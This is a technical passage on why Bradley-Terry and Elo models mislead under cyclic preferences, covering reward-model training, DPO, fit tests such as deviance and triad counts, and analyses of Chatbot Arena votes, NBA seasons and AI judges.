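Organisers often pair players with similar ratings to make the games more interesting. Tang and colleagues measured this by estimating ratings from half of each dataset, then correlating the ratings of opponents who met in the other half. The correlation was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.40 in chess and 0.37 for language models on Chatbot Arena. In chess, most games were between players within 20 percentile points of each other.

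When players are paired by rating, the ratings determine the schedule and the schedule affects the ratings. Suppose the organisers in the running example rank the three players, let only neighbours in the ranking play each other for many games, refit the ratings and repeat. If the first ranking is A, B, C, the only games are A–B and B–C. The fit to those games also ranks the players A, B, C, so the next round has the same pairings, and A never plays C, who would usually beat A.

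The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also confirm themselves, and each of the other three rankings leads to a self-confirming one after a single round. The starting order therefore determines who ends up permanently first. All three self-confirming rankings remain so even if the top and bottom players meet a tenth as often as each pair of neighbours.

The selection theorem assumes a fixed schedule, so it does not establish what happens in general when pairings respond to ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan cite a 2024 observation by Bolsinova and colleagues that ratings may then fail to converge, and attribute this to the ratings' dependence on the schedule.

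Players can also influence the schedule. Langholf mentions the temptation to seek out overrated opponents and avoid underrated ones. With a majority cycle, a player can gain by choosing opponents it is particularly good against, even when nobody's overall rating is unreasonable. In the running example, A would benefit from playing B as often as possible and C as rarely as possible.

### Whether more data helps

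Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan describe an implicit belief among Elo users that ratings will converge to meaningful estimates of skill if there are enough games between sufficiently varied opponents.

More data makes the estimates more precise for a given schedule, but the schedule still determines what they estimate. Tang and colleagues use Elo's link to gradient descent to show that, with a suitable shrinking step size, Elo's average loss over T games among N players exceeds that of the best fixed ratings by at most a constant times √(N/T), even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The excess vanishes as games accumulate, but the best fixed ratings are only the best for the games that took place. With only A–B and B–C games, those ratings give A a 95% chance against C.

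Evidence that Elo works well in practice also depends on which pairs are compared. Tang and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry model failed statistical tests on all eight of their real datasets, yet Elo often predicted the next game better than more flexible models. Players or matchmakers had chosen those games, often between opponents of similar strength. The good predictions are therefore much stronger evidence that the ratings can be trusted for similar pairings than for pairs that seldom meet.

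More varied opponents help when missing pairs cause the error. In the running example, a round robin improves the prediction for A against C but worsens the one for A against B, and no schedule makes all three predictions right.

In a round robin, the ranking has a definite meaning because it orders the items by their average win rate against the others. That average can be useful even when preferences are cyclic, as long as the pool of opponents is the one we care about. But it depends on the pool as well as the item, and adding two more copies of C to the running example changes which item comes first.

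## What happens in reward models trained on cyclic preferences

Reward models usually have even sparser data than chess ratings. Raters typically compare only two responses to each prompt, so the comparisons within a prompt can't form a cycle, and rewards could match every win rate if each could be set independently. But a network computes all its rewards with the same parameters, so an update that raises the reward of a detailed answer to one prompt tends to raise the rewards of detailed answers to other prompts. Preferences can therefore form a cycle among kinds of response even if no single prompt contains one.

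### Cycles between kinds of response

Suppose each response is concise, detailed or cautious, and each prompt comes with two responses of different kinds. Raters choose concise over detailed, detailed over cautious, and cautious over concise, each 90% of the time. What a network learns from these choices depends on which features of its input can affect the reward.

If the reward depends only on the kind of response, training fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the balanced 90% cycle, so the trained network assigns the same reward to all three kinds.

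A network that memorises individual pairs can do much better on its training data. If each prompt has only one comparison, the network can give every chosen response a far higher reward than the rejected one, and the training loss falls towards zero. If it has learned nothing about the kinds, its predictions on new prompts will be no better than chance. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the preferences are transitive.

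The kinds of answer being compared may also be predictable from the prompt. Suppose coding prompts always come with a concise and a detailed answer, travel prompts with a detailed and a cautious one, and medical prompts with a cautious and a concise one. The network can then learn the correct margin of 2.20 for each type of prompt, and will predict new choices well as long as the same pairings continue. Its reward for a cautious answer to a coding prompt is an extrapolation, with the same risk as comparing the ratings of chess players who never meet.

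These three cases follow from the form of the model, not from experiments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues, also without measuring it, that averaging is typical. If many of the chosen responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, training may raise the weight of detail and politeness for all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant.

Pukdee and colleagues measured how well training on one set of comparisons carries over to another. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with AI ratings. The model trained on HH-RLHF had an average margin of 10.8 and was right 74% of the time, while the one trained on SHP had an average margin of 8.8 and was right 78% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage,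 since HH-RLHF emphasises safety-related comparisons and UltraFeedback is broader. Large margins are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar pairs. The experiment can't be used to study cycles, because the test labels came from another reward model, which gives each response a single score, so the labels within a prompt are always transitive.

### An experiment with cyclic data

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, by training reward models on data they had selected to be cyclic. They used the UltraFeedback dataset, which rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They took prompts with at least three responses and looked for triples that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. In their example, A is more honest than B, B is more helpful than C, and C is more honest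 than A. They then labelled A as preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Each criterion on its own gives preferences without a cycle. On honesty alone the order is C, A, B, and the cycle appears only because helpfulness decides the comparison between B and C. The labels don't record which criterion decided each comparison, so a model has to learn from the choices alone.

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each using three of the four criteria. They trained two models on each dataset for 50 epochs, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. One was a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, and the other was their General Preference Model (GPM), which gives each response a vector instead of a single number and can represent cyclic preferences.

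| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy | GPM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

The abstract describes the Bradley-Terry model as behaving "like a random guess" on cyclic preferences. That fits the third dataset but overstates the failure on the other three, where accuracy is about 62%. Scores can do better than guessing on a cycle of three items, because any strict ranking of the items agrees with either one or two of the three preferences. Accuracy over complete cycles must therefore lie between 33% and 67%. If the test covered all three pairs of each cycle equally, 62% would mean that the model's ranking agreed with two of the three preferences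 for roughly 86% of the triples.

One possible reason is that a single criterion often decides two of the three pairs. In the example above, a model that ranked only by honesty would be correct about two thirds of the time. It would be wrong about B and C, and further training could not correct that without making it wrong about one of the other two pairs.

The experiment confirms that a real network has the limitation the algebra predicts, but it reveals little about ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues searched for cycles and kept only those, so the results don't show how common cycles are. The labels contain no noise, the datasets are small, and the test pairs come from the same datasets as the training pairs. The GPM's perfect score may therefore be partly due to training on the same or similar prompts.

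Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, ran a related test with a fourth response that beats all three members of the cycle. They compared the GPM with their own model, which adds an ordinary reward to a cyclic part. Accuracy rose in two stages, from about 50% to about 75% and then to 100%. A GPM with only two dimensions never learned the cycle.

The plateau at 75% can be explained if all six pairs are equally common. Three pairs include the dominant response, and scores can order those correctly. The other three form the cycle, and guessing gets half of them right on average, which brings overall accuracy to 75%. A Bradley-Terry model could order at most five of the six pairs correctly, or 83%. Huang and colleagues' main comparison did not include a Bradley-Terry model, so it does not replicate the earlier result.

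Another experiment trained the models on a standard preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. With Gemma-2B-it as the base, the Bradley-Terry model scored 55.9%, the better of two GPMs 56.4%, and the better of two combined models 57.6%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding scores were 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%. These gaps are much smaller than those on the cyclic data, and they may have causes other than cycles, since the more flexible models also have more parameters in their final layer.

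### Hidden context

Zhang and colleagues created cycles by removing the criterion from the data, but similar omissions can happen by accident. Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), use the term hidden context for information that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

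When raters disagree, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, according to Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem from the section on maximum likelihood. With equal numbers of comparisons, this means ranking them by total wins. The effect can be large even without a majority cycle. Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about household chemicals. A is complete, B leaves out one dangerous detail, and C is vague. 55% of the raters judge by helpfulness and rank them A, B, C, while the other 45% judge by safety and rank them B, C, A.

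| Pair | Raters' choices | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A majority considers A the best answer, but the fit puts B first because everyone prefers B to C. Without C, A would come first. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. B is nobody's last choice, so it may be a reasonable compromise. But the developer never chose Borda count to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the result depends on which other answers happened to be in the data.

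If the input included each rater's instructions, the model could learn a separate reward for each group and fit both rankings. Pairwise choices alone often can't show that the groups exist. When raters split evenly on every pair, they may all be indifferent, or half may hold one ranking and half its reverse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices do not identify the mixture of rater types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Here, rankings of three responses would separate the two explanations, because the divided raters would produce only two of the six possible orders.

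### Data that cannot show a cycle

Developers sometimes create preference data without raters. For example, they might take good responses from a strong language model and bad ones from a weak model, then label every good response as preferred. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the good and bad responses are drawn independently of each other for each prompt, a Bradley-Terry model can always represent the resulting preferences exactly.

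The proof is short. Let p₊(y) be the probability that the good source produces response y, and p₋(y) the probability that the bad source does. For two responses y and z, the data contain "y chosen, z rejected" in proportion to p₊(y)p₋(z), and the opposite in proportion to p₊(z)p₋(y). The odds in favour of y are therefore

[p₊(y) / p₋(y)] ÷ [p₊(z) / p₋(z)].

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with strength p₊/p₋, so the score of a response is ln(p₊/p₋). The next table gives an example with three possible responses.

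| Response | Good source | Bad source | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |

In these data, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 83% and A beats C 94%, and the cycle sum is exactly zero. It would be zero even if everyone preferred C to A, because nobody compared the two. The reward measures how much more likely a response is to come from the good source. A perfect fit to such data therefore results from how the developer built them, and we can't infer from it whether human preferences are transitive.

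Real choices can show a cycle because the rejected response depends on the chosen one. In the balanced 90% cycle, each of the three items makes up a third of the chosen responses and a third of the rejected ones, so p₊/p₋ is 1 for all of them. But when A is chosen, the rejected item is B 90% of the time. All the evidence of the cycle is in this pairing, so re-pairing chosen and rejected responses at random would destroy it.

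Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence between the chosen and rejected responses as a warning sign, for example when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. This sign is useful but not conclusive, because the responses can be dependent even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. By the converse of their theorem, for any preferences that fit the model, some independent design would produce the same preference probabilities, but the actual data need not have come from that design.

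Taking good and bad responses from separate sources can also make the comparisons too easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

### From margins to the trained model

A developer uses the reward model to train a language model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence from the reference, multiplied by a constant β. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the best possible solution gives each response a probability proportional to

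π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for response y and r(y) is its reward. Dividing the expression for one response by that for another shows how a margin affects training: the odds between the two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(margin/β).

In the running example, raters choose A over B 90% of the time, a log odds of 2.20, but the cycle shrinks the fitted margin to 0.69. The table compares the factors by which training would multiply the odds of A over B.

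| β | Margin of 2.20 | Fitted margin of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion | about 1,000 |

With β at 1, the distortion in the margin matters. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, the trained model produces A 9 times as often as B with a margin of 2.20, but only twice as often with the fitted margin. With β at 0.1, both factors are so large that B almost disappears either way, and the size of the margin matters much less than the order.

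The order of the fitted rewards can also be questionable. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probabilities, then a model trained on the fitted rewards with β at 1 produces A 48% of the time, C 28% and B 24%. With β at 0.1, it produces A more than 99% of the time, although raters prefer C to A 60% of the time. In a balanced cycle the three rewards are equal, so training leaves the odds among the three responses unchanged for any β, just as it would if raters were indifferent.

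A more accurate reward model could not pass on all three preferences in this way. It would have to multiply the odds of A over B by 9, B over C by 7/3 and C over A by 3/2, which would increase the product of the three odds by a factor of 31.5. But that product is always 1, because the final language model has one probability for each response. A Bradley-Terry fit has the same constraint.

The formula describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. Some methods also rescale the rewards first. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Rewards of 0.02, 0 and −0.02 then have almost the same effect as rewards of 2, 0 and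 −2. If a cycle has produced a near-tie, this rescaling can make small random differences between the rewards affect training as much as large ones would. This follows from the rescaling formula, which doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. It might therefore seem to avoid the problem of one score per response. But DPO starts from the same optimum and solves it for the reward:

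r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant for the prompt.

Here π(y) is the probability that the language model in training gives to response y. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant, and the predicted probability that raters choose y over z becomes

σ(β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β ln[π(z)/π₀(z)]).

DPO still gives each response one number, β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. The predicted log odds for a pair of responses are the difference between their two numbers, so they add up to zero around every loop. Zhang and colleagues also point out that DPO learns a reward model implicitly and still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences.

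If the language model is flexible enough, DPO on the running example gives the same result as fitting rewards first and then optimising with the KL penalty. In a balanced cycle, DPO leaves the odds among the three responses the same as in the reference model. Shared parameters matter in the same way as before, because most DPO datasets compare only two responses per prompt.

### Whether the right order is enough

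*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) defends scalar rewards by arguing that they need order consistency, meaning that the learned reward ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward, but don't need to predict choice probabilities. Order consistency is enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, because the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't affect which answer is kept.

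This is a good reply to the complaint that margins are inaccurate, at least when the reward model is used to select answers. It is a weaker reply for training with a KL penalty, where the margins determine how far the odds move. It also assumes that a true order exists, and cyclic majorities have none.

Optimising for the order of the responses can still help when preferences are cyclic. In the running example, directly minimising ordering errors would give the ranking A, B, C, which agrees with more of the individual choices than the Bradley-Terry ranking does. The paper proposes a loss of this kind and proves that minimising it brings the learned order close to the true one with high probability.

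A reward model can rank responses in the wrong order even when the preferences contain no cycle, as the household chemicals example showed. Strong stochastic transitivity and equal numbers of comparisons would together prevent such reversals, but a developer who has only two responses per prompt can rarely check either condition.

### Results after training

Replacing the Bradley-Terry reward model has had mixed effects on the language models being trained. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Bradley-Terry reward models and with GPMs, in four settings that combined two reward model sizes with two training methods. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4-turbo. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the GPM gave a higher win rate after the third round in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But it also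 produced longer answers, which judges tend to favour. When the win rate was corrected for length, the Bradley-Terry model was ahead in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

Umer and colleagues report a much larger advantage for the GPM in a later experiment. Their method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. However, their method also rescales each dimension of the preference separately and adjusts training when one dimension starts to dominate. The gain may come from these changes rather than the ability to represent cycles. Neither experiment trained the language model on preferences known to be cyclic, so they don't show how much a cycle in real human choices would harm the final model.

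## Testing whether the model fits

A Bradley-Terry fit always produces scores that put the options in order, even when the choices have no consistent order, so the scores alone are not evidence that the people or AI systems that made the choices have coherent preferences. To judge that, we need the residuals, which are the gaps between the observed win rates and those the scores predict.

Research on the preferences of language models faces this problem. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome with a version of Thurstone's model. They also reported how often triples of outcomes formed cycles and how accurately the utilities predicted the choices. Both checks could have exposed incoherent preferences, but neither tests whether the fitted margins match the observed ones. The earlier example,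 in which A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62%, and A beats C 52%, would pass both checks, although the Bradley-Terry fit gives the largest margin to A and C, the most evenly matched pair.

### A test for one triple

The simplest design is a closed triple: three items with repeated labels on all three pairs. The labels should be independent, and within each pair, each item should appear first about half the time so that a preference for the first option doesn't look like a cycle. We then add the estimated log odds around the loop and compare the sum with its standard error. If one item won k comparisons of a pair and the other won l, the variance of that pair's log odds is roughly 1/k + 1/l. The standard error of the cycle sum is the square root of the three pairs' total variance.

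In the running example, with 100 labels per pair, A beats B 90 times, B beats C 70 times and C beats A 60 times. The cycle sum is 3.45 and its variance is 0.111 + 0.048 + 0.042 = 0.200, so its standard error is 0.45. The cycle sum is 7.7 standard errors from zero, the value the Bradley-Terry model requires.

For more than three items, we need a test that covers every loop at once. The usual choice is the deviance, which compares the fit with a saturated model, one that gives each pair its own probability. If item i won k_ij of its n_ij comparisons with item j, and the fit predicts a probability of p̂_ij, then

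deviance = 2 Σ [k_ij ln(k_ij / (n_ij p̂_ij)) + k_ji ln(k_ji / (n_ij p̂_ji))],

where the sum counts each pair once. This is twice the number of comparisons times the average KL divergence from the section on maximum likelihood. For the running example it is 2 × 300 × 0.1252 ≈ 75.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and every pair has plenty of labels, the deviance approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. On a connected comparison graph, its degrees of freedom equal the number of compared pairs minus the number of items, plus one. Three items with three pairs give one degree of freedom. In that case, a deviance above 3.84 occurs by chance only 5% of the time, so a deviance of 75 rules out the model.

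A typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt. The same formula gives zero degrees of freedom in that case, so the model's fit cannot be tested within a prompt.

The chi-squared approximation is poor when pairs have few labels or very lopsided results. A parametric bootstrap avoids it:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model and record the deviance.
2. Simulate new labels from the fitted probabilities, with the same number of labels for each pair.
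3. Refit the model to the simulated labels and record the new deviance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated deviances that are at least as large as the real one.

Neither method corrects for labels that depend on each other. Suppose each of ten raters judges the same pair ten times and repeats their first answer every time. The 100 labels carry no more information than ten, and the deviance is about ten times too large. A large deviance could therefore come from repeated answers by a few raters, even if the population's preferences fit the model perfectly.

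With many items, the largest cycle sum among all the triples can look significant by chance. Ten items have 120 triples, so about six would look significant at the 5% level even if the model were true. The deviance tests the overall fit with a single test, after which the individual triples can suggest where the misfit lies.

### How many labels a test needs

Mild cycles are much harder to detect. Suppose each item beats the next 55% of the time. The cycle sum is 0.60, and with 100 labels per pair its standard error is 0.35. Even if the observed win rates were exactly 55%, the deviance would be 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Sampling error will sometimes raise the deviance above 3.84, but the test detects this cycle only about 41% of the time.

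| Each item beats the next with probability | Chance of detection with 100 labels per pair | Labels per pair for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 11% | about 1,640 |
| 0.55 | 41% | about 260 |
| 0.60 | 93% | about 66 |
| 2/3 | over 99% | about 25 |

The number of labels needed to detect a cycle grows with the inverse square of the cycle sum, so a cycle half as strong takes about four times as many. A non-significant result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence about whether mild cycles exist. With a very large sample, the test will reject the model even for cycles too weak to matter, so it helps to report the size of the misfit alongside the p-value.

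### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing applied these methods to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one. The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only the pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group has 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which leaves 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 degrees of freedom.

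The deviance was 70.6, and the bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.007. Xing also measured the cyclic share, the fraction of the squared log odds, weighted by votes, that scores cannot reproduce, and found it was 4.2%. Noise makes this share positive even when the model holds, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted scores. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and 0.8% of them had a share of at least 4.2% (p = 0.008).

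The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, and part of this loss is noise. If the model were true, we would expect a deviance of about 43, the number of degrees of freedom, so only the excess of 27.6, or about 0.0013 bits per comparison, is evidence of real misfit. A balanced cycle in which each item beats the next 52% of the time would produce the same loss. For comparison, the cyclic share in the running example is 69%.

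The result also depends on how the analysis treats ties and pairs with few votes. It remained significant when Xing required 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the result was clearly not significant when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes. Xing attributes this to many uninformative votes diluting the signal. That is plausible, since counting ties this way pulls every win rate towards 1/2, but it means the evidence for cycles comes from voters who expressed a preference.

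No individual cycle stands out. The most extreme triangle had a cycle sum about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many triangles Xing examined. The data also combine votes from different voters on different prompts, which can create a cyclic component even when each voter is consistent. The test covers only 15% of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 models. The test is good evidence that no set of scores describes these votes exactly, but it doesn't identify any group of models that beat each other in a circle.

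### Counting cyclic triads

The oldest test in this area counts cycles directly. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed it in 1940 for a judge who compares every pair of n items once. A triad is a set of three items, and in a transitive triad exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with a wins comes top in a(a − 1)/2 triads, so

cyclic triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a_i(a_i − 1)/2.

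Five items with 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 wins form 10 triads, of which 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 are transitive and 4 are cyclic. A judge who flipped a coin for every pair would produce 2.5 cyclic triads on average.

Kendall and Babington Smith tested whether a judge is guessing by comparing the number of cyclic triples with the average expected from coin flips. A count well below that average shows that the judge is not guessing, but not that the Bradley-Terry model fits. To test the fit, we have to compare the count with counts from data simulated from the fitted model. Even then, the count does not reflect how large each majority is, and it does not detect inconsistencies that fall short of a majority cycle.

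Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, measured this loss. Their method is for comparisons with a measured margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game, instead of only a winner. They fit scores by least squares and add up the squared residuals, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. Jiang and colleagues had proposed this sum as a certificate of reliability, without a formal test. Singh and Davidov worked out its distribution, which has the same number of degrees of freedom as the deviance.

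One simulation had 30 items, ten comparisons per pair, and only two cyclic triads out of 4,060. A test that didn't use the data would reject the model 5% of the time.

| Test statistic | Share of simulations in which the test rejected the model |
|---|---|
| Number of majority cycles | 8% |
| Number of triads with a significant cycle sum | 50% |
| Sum of squared residuals | 82% |

Targeting the triads suspected of being cyclic can raise the power further, but targeting the wrong ones can greatly reduce it. In a simulation with three weaker cyclic triads, a test aimed at those triads detected the misfit 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the general test, which uses the sum of squared residuals. When the cycles were twice as strong, the general test detected them almost every time, but a test aimed at the wrong triads detected them only 35% of the time.

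Pairs with few comparisons also weaken the general test, because each adds noise and a degree of freedom. In simulations with very uneven numbers of comparisons, Singh and Davidov detected a cycle 11% of the time when they used every pair and 68% of the time when they summed the residuals only for pairs with at least ten comparisons. This supports Xing's decision to leave out pairs with few votes. It is legitimate to choose pairs by their number of comparisons, but choosing them by their results would bias the test.

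If the comparison graph has no loops, every residual is zero and the test has no power. Singh and Davidov state that the compared pairs must also include all three sides of an inconsistent triad. This seems too strict, because the six-item ring from the section on margins contains no triangles, but least squares would still leave a residual on every pair.

The general test can also miss a few cycles among many items. Singh and Davidov prove that when the number of cyclic triads grows more slowly than the number of items, the test eventually cannot detect them. Testing a small group of suspect items separately can restore the power, if we choose the group in advance. Singh and Davidov note that finding such a group from the data may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

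Singh and Davidov only sketch a version for the Bradley-Terry model. It replaces the average difference with the win rate, and the difference in scores with the predicted probability. They call it not fully satisfactory because it doesn't account for each result being either a win or a loss. A win rate near 1/2 varies more from sample to sample than one near 0.9, but their sum gives both the same weight. The deviance doesn't have this problem if each pair has many labels.

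### Nine basketball seasons

Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA) between 2015 and 2025, leaving out the one that COVID-19 disrupted. Each season has 30 teams. The p-value was below 0.001 in eight seasons and 0.045 in 2023–24, so a single score per team does not describe the results.

The misfit may not come from lasting matchups between teams. Singh and Davidov identified cyclic teams by removing teams involved in majority cycles until no cycles were left. They labelled 12 of the 30 teams as cyclic in 2023–24. A cyclic team had a 51% chance of being cyclic again the next season, compared with 39% for the other teams. They also tested whether one season's cyclic teams would show significant misfit in tournaments simulated from the next season's results. The rejection rate at the 5% level ranged from 2% to 70% and was above one half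 for only two of the eight pairs of seasons.

The labels are noisy because NBA teams meet only a few times a season, so a cycle can easily form by chance. Injuries and trades can also change a team's strength for weeks at a time, which violates the test's assumption of independent errors. The p-values are strong evidence against one fixed score per team, but the low persistence makes a stable rock-paper-scissors pattern between teams less likely.

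### Many items with few labels each

The deviance needs many labels per pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) studies testing with many items and as few as two labels per pair. It examines how far the true probabilities must be from every Bradley-Terry model before a minimax test, one that does as well as possible in the worst case, can reliably detect the difference. This distance is roughly the typical error per pair in the best Bradley-Terry approximation.

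If raters compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest detectable distance from the Bradley-Terry model is proportional to 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh prove that their test achieves this rate and that no test can beat it by more than a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of items therefore halves the smallest detectable distance, even with the same number of labels per pair.

A rough calculation explains the rate. Each pair gives an estimate of its squared error, with noise of order 1/k. There are about n²/2 pairs, so averaging over them divides the noise by a multiple of n. We can therefore detect an average squared error of order 1/(nk), and taking the square root gives the rate.

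The test needs at least two labels per pair. To estimate a pair's squared error, we have to estimate p², where p is the probability that the first item wins. Two independent comparisons let us do this, because the first item wins both with probability p². With only one label, we cannot tell whether the model predicts the pair badly or the result was just unlikely.

Makur and Singh build their test on a random walk that, at each step, is more likely to move to an item that often beats the current one. The Bradley-Terry model holds if and only if, in the long run, the walk crosses from i to j as often as from j to i for every compared pair. With a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors, the walk goes round the loop more often in one direction than the other. The test statistic estimates how far the walk is from equal crossings in both directions.

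The theory assumes that no probability is too close to 0 or 1, that the comparison graph is well connected, and that each item has a similar number of opponents. A sparse random graph can meet the conditions on the graph with only about kn log n comparisons in total. The theory does not give the exact cut-off for rejecting the model, so in their experiments Makur and Singh set it by a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to see how large the statistic gets by chance. As they point out, no test can check pairs that nobody has compared.

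### Three kinds of misfit

A significant deviance does not identify the cause. The logistic curve may have the wrong shape, the preferences may violate strong stochastic transitivity without a majority cycle, or there may be a majority cycle. The size of the cycle sum does not settle the question, as three earlier examples show:

| Example | p_AB | p_BC | p_AC | Cycle sum | Strong transitivity | Majority cycle |
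|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy curve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.949 | 1.47 | holds | no |
| Answer with a typo | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.76 | fails | no |
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 3.45 | fails | yes |

To check the logistic curve, we can plot each pair's observed win rate against its fitted margin. If only the curve is wrong, the points lie close to a different rising curve. If there is a cycle, pairs with similar margins can have very different win rates, so no single curve fits them.

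The method in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* does this check by fitting the curve as well as the scores. It starts with the logistic curve and fits the scores, then replaces the curve with the non-decreasing one that best matches the observed win rates, and repeats these two steps. The training error never rises between rounds, but the procedure may stop before reaching the best possible fit. If the misfit largely disappears, the logistic curve was probably the problem.

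A flexible curve always fits the training data at least as well as the logistic one, so the two should be compared on new choices. According to the paper, the learned curve can predict a probability of exactly zero, which would make the logarithmic loss infinite if that result occurred, whereas squared error would stay finite. The check also needs at least four items, and preferably many more, because some curve nearly always fits three items that satisfy the strong condition.

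To test strong stochastic transitivity, we look for triples in which A beats B and B beats C, but A's lead over C is smaller than the larger of the other two leads. In the typo example, A beats B 90% of the time and C only 70%. With 100 labels per pair, the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is unlikely to be noise. No increasing curve from score differences to win probabilities can fit such a triple.

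A majority cycle requires all three majorities to be real, so the evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for the least certain majority. In the running example, the majority for C over A rests on 60 labels out of 100, and a fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 100 flips 2.8% of the time. Given the deviance of 75, we can be almost certain that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but we can be only moderately confident that there is a majority cycle. If C's true win rate against A were just below one half, the preferences would violate the strong condition but not the weak one.

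Showing that a majority cycle exists takes more labels than showing that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. If each item in a three-item cycle beats the next 55% of the time, about 260 labels per pair give an 80% chance of rejecting the model. We need about 960 labels per pair for an 80% chance that all three majorities are individually significant in one-sided tests at the 5% level. If we search many triples for a cycle, we also need a stricter significance threshold.

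### Noise or real cycles in AI judges

Many developers use language models as judges to compare responses. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often such judges produce cycles. Each judge compared all six pairs of the four responses to each prompt in RewardBench 2. The share of prompts with at least one cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

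Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random measurement error. They assume that each set of responses has a true ranking and that each comparison independently has the same chance of contradicting it. When they simulated judges under these assumptions, 85% of the comparisons that their cycle-removing method discarded were errors. This supports the method if cycles are noise, but the simulation can't test whether they are, because every simulated cycle comes from error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that responses may excel in different ways and produce genuine intransitivity, in which case their method could remove valid preferences.

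Random errors in only about 1.7% to 2.9% of comparisons would produce the observed cycle rates of 5.0% to 8.2%. Suppose a judge makes one error among the six comparisons for a prompt. In three of the six pairs, the responses are next to each other in the true ranking, and an error just swaps them. An error on any of the other three pairs creates a cycle. When errors are rare, the share of prompts with a cycle is therefore about three times the chance of an error in any one comparison.

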